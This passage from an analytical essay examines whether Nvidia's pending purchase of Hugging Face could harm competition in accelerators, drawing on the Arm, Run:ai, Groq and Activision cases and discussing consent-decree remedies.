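In this example, a ban loses money because users notice it and leave, while a delay makes money because few users do. Hugging Face's own profit hardly matters in either case.

The result for a delay is sensitive to R. Nvidia would break even if about $5 billion of rivals' sales depended on the site, and would lose money if the figure were lower. It could well be that low today, because AMD's largest customers employ their own kernel engineers, but it would rise if AMD won more small customers. While Nvidia sells every chip it can make, winning a customer from AMD adds little to its sales, so its incentive to foreclose would be stronger once chips were plentiful.

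The effect on competition is the hardest part to prove. The harm would mainly affect small buyers, which might pay more for Nvidia's chips because the alternatives worked badly, and new chipmakers that need those buyers to get started. US law requires the government to show that a purchase may substantially lessen competition, and a judge might ask how much these small buyers matter in a market where the biggest buyers order gigawatts of computing capacity.

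### Arm and Run:ai

Nvidia has been through this kind of review before, with opposite results. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other chipmakers, many of which competed with Nvidia.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia's purchase of Arm in December 2021. It argued that Nvidia could withhold or degrade Arm's technology for rivals that made cloud processors, networking chips and driver-assistance systems. Nvidia might also see confidential plans that customers had shared with Arm. The FTC expected Arm to drop work that would help the industry but hurt Nvidia. British and EU authorities had similar concerns, and Nvidia's offers to keep licensing Arm's designs fairly did not satisfy them. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, and Arm's owner, SoftBank, kept the $1.25 billion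 that Nvidia had paid in advance.

No court ruled on the Arm deal, so it is better evidence of what authorities will argue than of what a judge would accept.

The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions in December 2024. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, and it examined whether Nvidia might harm competition by making its GPUs work badly with competing schedulers, or by making Run:ai's software work badly with competing GPUs. It concluded that neither was a serious concern, because Run:ai didn't have a significant position among GPU schedulers and customers could use credible alternatives or write their own.

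Hugging Face resembles Arm in that Nvidia's competitors use it and some show its engineers confidential work before a release. But a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, whereas a chip company that has built its products on Arm's designs needs years to replace them. The reasoning in the Run:ai decision doesn't help Nvidia much, because Hugging Face is by far the largest site of its kind. An authority that wanted to clear the purchase would have to argue that users could easily switch, rather than that Hugging Face is unimportant.

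| Purchase | Signed or announced | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Arm | September 2020 | Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022 | About 17 months |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | April 2024 | Closed in December 2024 | About 8 months |
| Qualcomm and Modular | 24 June 2026 | Closed on 28 July | 34 days |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | 2 September 2026 | Pending on 5 December | 94 days so far |
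| AMD and World Labs | 26 September 2026 | Closed on 13 November | 48 days |

AMD took 48 days to buy World Labs. That was enough time for the companies to prepare a notice and wait 30 days, but hardly enough for a second request, so US officials probably saw no serious problem. AMD is the challenger in accelerators, many other companies make world models, and customers can view World Labs' scenes on any hardware. The deal's quick closing is therefore weak evidence of how authorities will treat Nvidia.

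### Groq, and deals that avoid review

Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq in December 2025 rather than buying the company, and also hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) cites Nvidia's annual report, which lists $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, less than the $20 billion previously reported. The $17 billion total is still more than twice Groq's previous valuation of about $7 billion.

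US rules require companies to notify the government when they acquire shares or assets above a certain value. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count, and neither does hiring people. So Nvidia could pay $17 billion without the waiting period that AMD observed when buying a company for half that amount.

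The Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid review. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia replied that Groq was "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) points out that this defends the deal's result but doesn't address its structure.

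Nvidia's purpose matters because, under the notification rules, officials must look at the substance of a deal if the companies arranged it to avoid filing. Stanciuc expects that purpose to be hard to prove. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, and engineers are free to change jobs. But Nvidia's accounts provide some evidence. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price, about 85%, as goodwill, and only $2.5 billion as technology. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises when a company acquires a business. Merger law uses different tests, so the entry doesn't decide the case, but it casts some doubt on the description of the deal as a licence.

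A fine would hardly deter Nvidia. The maximum penalty for failing to report a deal is a little over $50,000 a day, or less than $20 million for a year. Nvidia's net income in the October quarter was $65.3 billion, or about $20 million every 40 minutes. Officials could also challenge the deal itself, because merger law applies to acquisitions whether or not companies had to report them, but Reuters describes an attempt to unwind it as unlikely.

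Groq arguably deserved closer scrutiny than Hugging Face because it designed accelerators that competed with Nvidia's. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January that the agency had begun examining such arrangements, and senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked both agencies to investigate several of them, according to Wallstreetcn. The practice may be spreading to model companies. In August Wallstreetcn carried a report that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license models from the AI company Poolside, invest another $1 billion and hire more than 100 employees. If officials scrutinise ordinary purchases but not these arrangements, chipmakers will have good reason to use them more often.

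### The case for letting Nvidia buy Hugging Face

Nvidia presents Hugging Face as an open alternative to the closed systems of companies such as OpenAI. In *Nvidia postQ*, Kyal (2026) expects the purchase to give Hugging Face more support and infrastructure. If that makes open models better and easier to use, companies that now pay for closed models, including those that run models on AMD's hardware, will have more choice.

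US merger law gives this argument limited weight. The companies have to show that the benefit is likely and that they couldn't get it without merging. Funding alone would fail the second requirement, since Nvidia offered Hugging Face $500 million in 2025 without buying it. Courts are also reluctant to let a benefit in one market make up for harm in another, and here the benefit would come mostly in models and the harm in accelerators.

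Still, only ownership would let Nvidia keep funding a free service for the sake of its chip sales without needing other shareholders to agree. Blocking the deal would also not guarantee that Hugging Face stayed neutral, because other companies were bidding for it. Clearing the deal with binding conditions therefore looks better than banning it, provided that someone can enforce the conditions.

### When a promise binds

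Nvidia's pledges about Hugging Face give rival chipmakers little protection in their present form. If Nvidia knew that a statement in its filing was false, its investors might be able to sue, but AMD probably couldn't. Nvidia could also make a promise honestly now and change its policy later. Huang's own pledge, that nobody would have to use Nvidia computing, is even weaker. *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026) describes his resignation in November as abrupt. It left Colette Kress as interim chief executive, and neither she nor a permanent successor has any obvious legal duty to keep his pledge.

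Nvidia could turn the pledges into contracts with the companies they are supposed to protect. Microsoft did this when it bought the games company Activision Blizzard, signing ten-year agreements to supply games to competitors, including Nvidia's streaming service. A US judge gave those agreements weight when she refused to block the purchase in 2023. A similar contract could let AMD sue if Hugging Face stopped reviewing AMD's software fixes on equal terms.

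A consent decree goes further by turning the company's promises into a court order. The Justice Department files a lawsuit together with a proposed settlement, the public has 60 days to comment, and a judge decides whether the settlement serves the public interest. Once the judge approves it, the company risks punishment for contempt if it breaks its promises.

Google accepted a consent decree in 2011 when it bought ITA, whose software many travel sites used to search for flights. The decree required Google to keep licensing the software to those sites for five years and to keep spending about as much on developing it as ITA had. It also limited who inside Google could see the sites' confidential information. The spending requirement is particularly relevant to Hugging Face because a company can keep a product available to rivals while letting it deteriorate.

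A decree for Hugging Face would need more precise terms than "support for other hardware". It could require Nvidia to keep a minimum number of AMD and other test machines running, and to review fixes for rivals' chips about as quickly as fixes for its own. Much of this is easy to measure, because public code repositories record when someone submits a fix and when the maintainers accept it. If the median wait were three days for Nvidia's fixes and twenty for AMD's, Nvidia would have to explain the difference. The reason might be innocent, such as poorly tested code, so someone with engineering knowledge would have to read a sample of the fixes.

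An independent monitor could check things outsiders can't see, such as whether Nvidia's sales staff use Hugging Face's download records to find companies testing AMD's chips. The decree could prohibit this and require Nvidia to log every employee who opens the records, and the monitor could inspect the logs. The same arrangement could protect models that Google or Mistral share before release. The monitor could also read the rule that assigns requests to inference providers and test it against real traffic.

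Monitoring is expensive and decrees expire, so some authorities prefer to change who controls the asset. Nvidia could give Transformers to the foundation that already holds PyTorch and vLLM, and several chipmakers could supply maintainers. Nvidia would still employ most of the people who know the library best, but it could no longer decide alone when to merge AMD's fixes. The site, its rankings and its download records would still need other safeguards.

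Conditions can also conflict with later laws. In 2020 China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The United States then restricted which chips Nvidia could sell there. In 2025 China's regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken its antitrust law. Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report lists financial penalties and business restrictions as possible results. A US decree that required Hugging Face to host every developer's models could create a similar conflict if Washington restricted Chinese models. The decree would need an exception for models that the law forbids, written narrowly enough that Nvidia couldn't use it to remove models that were merely inconvenient.
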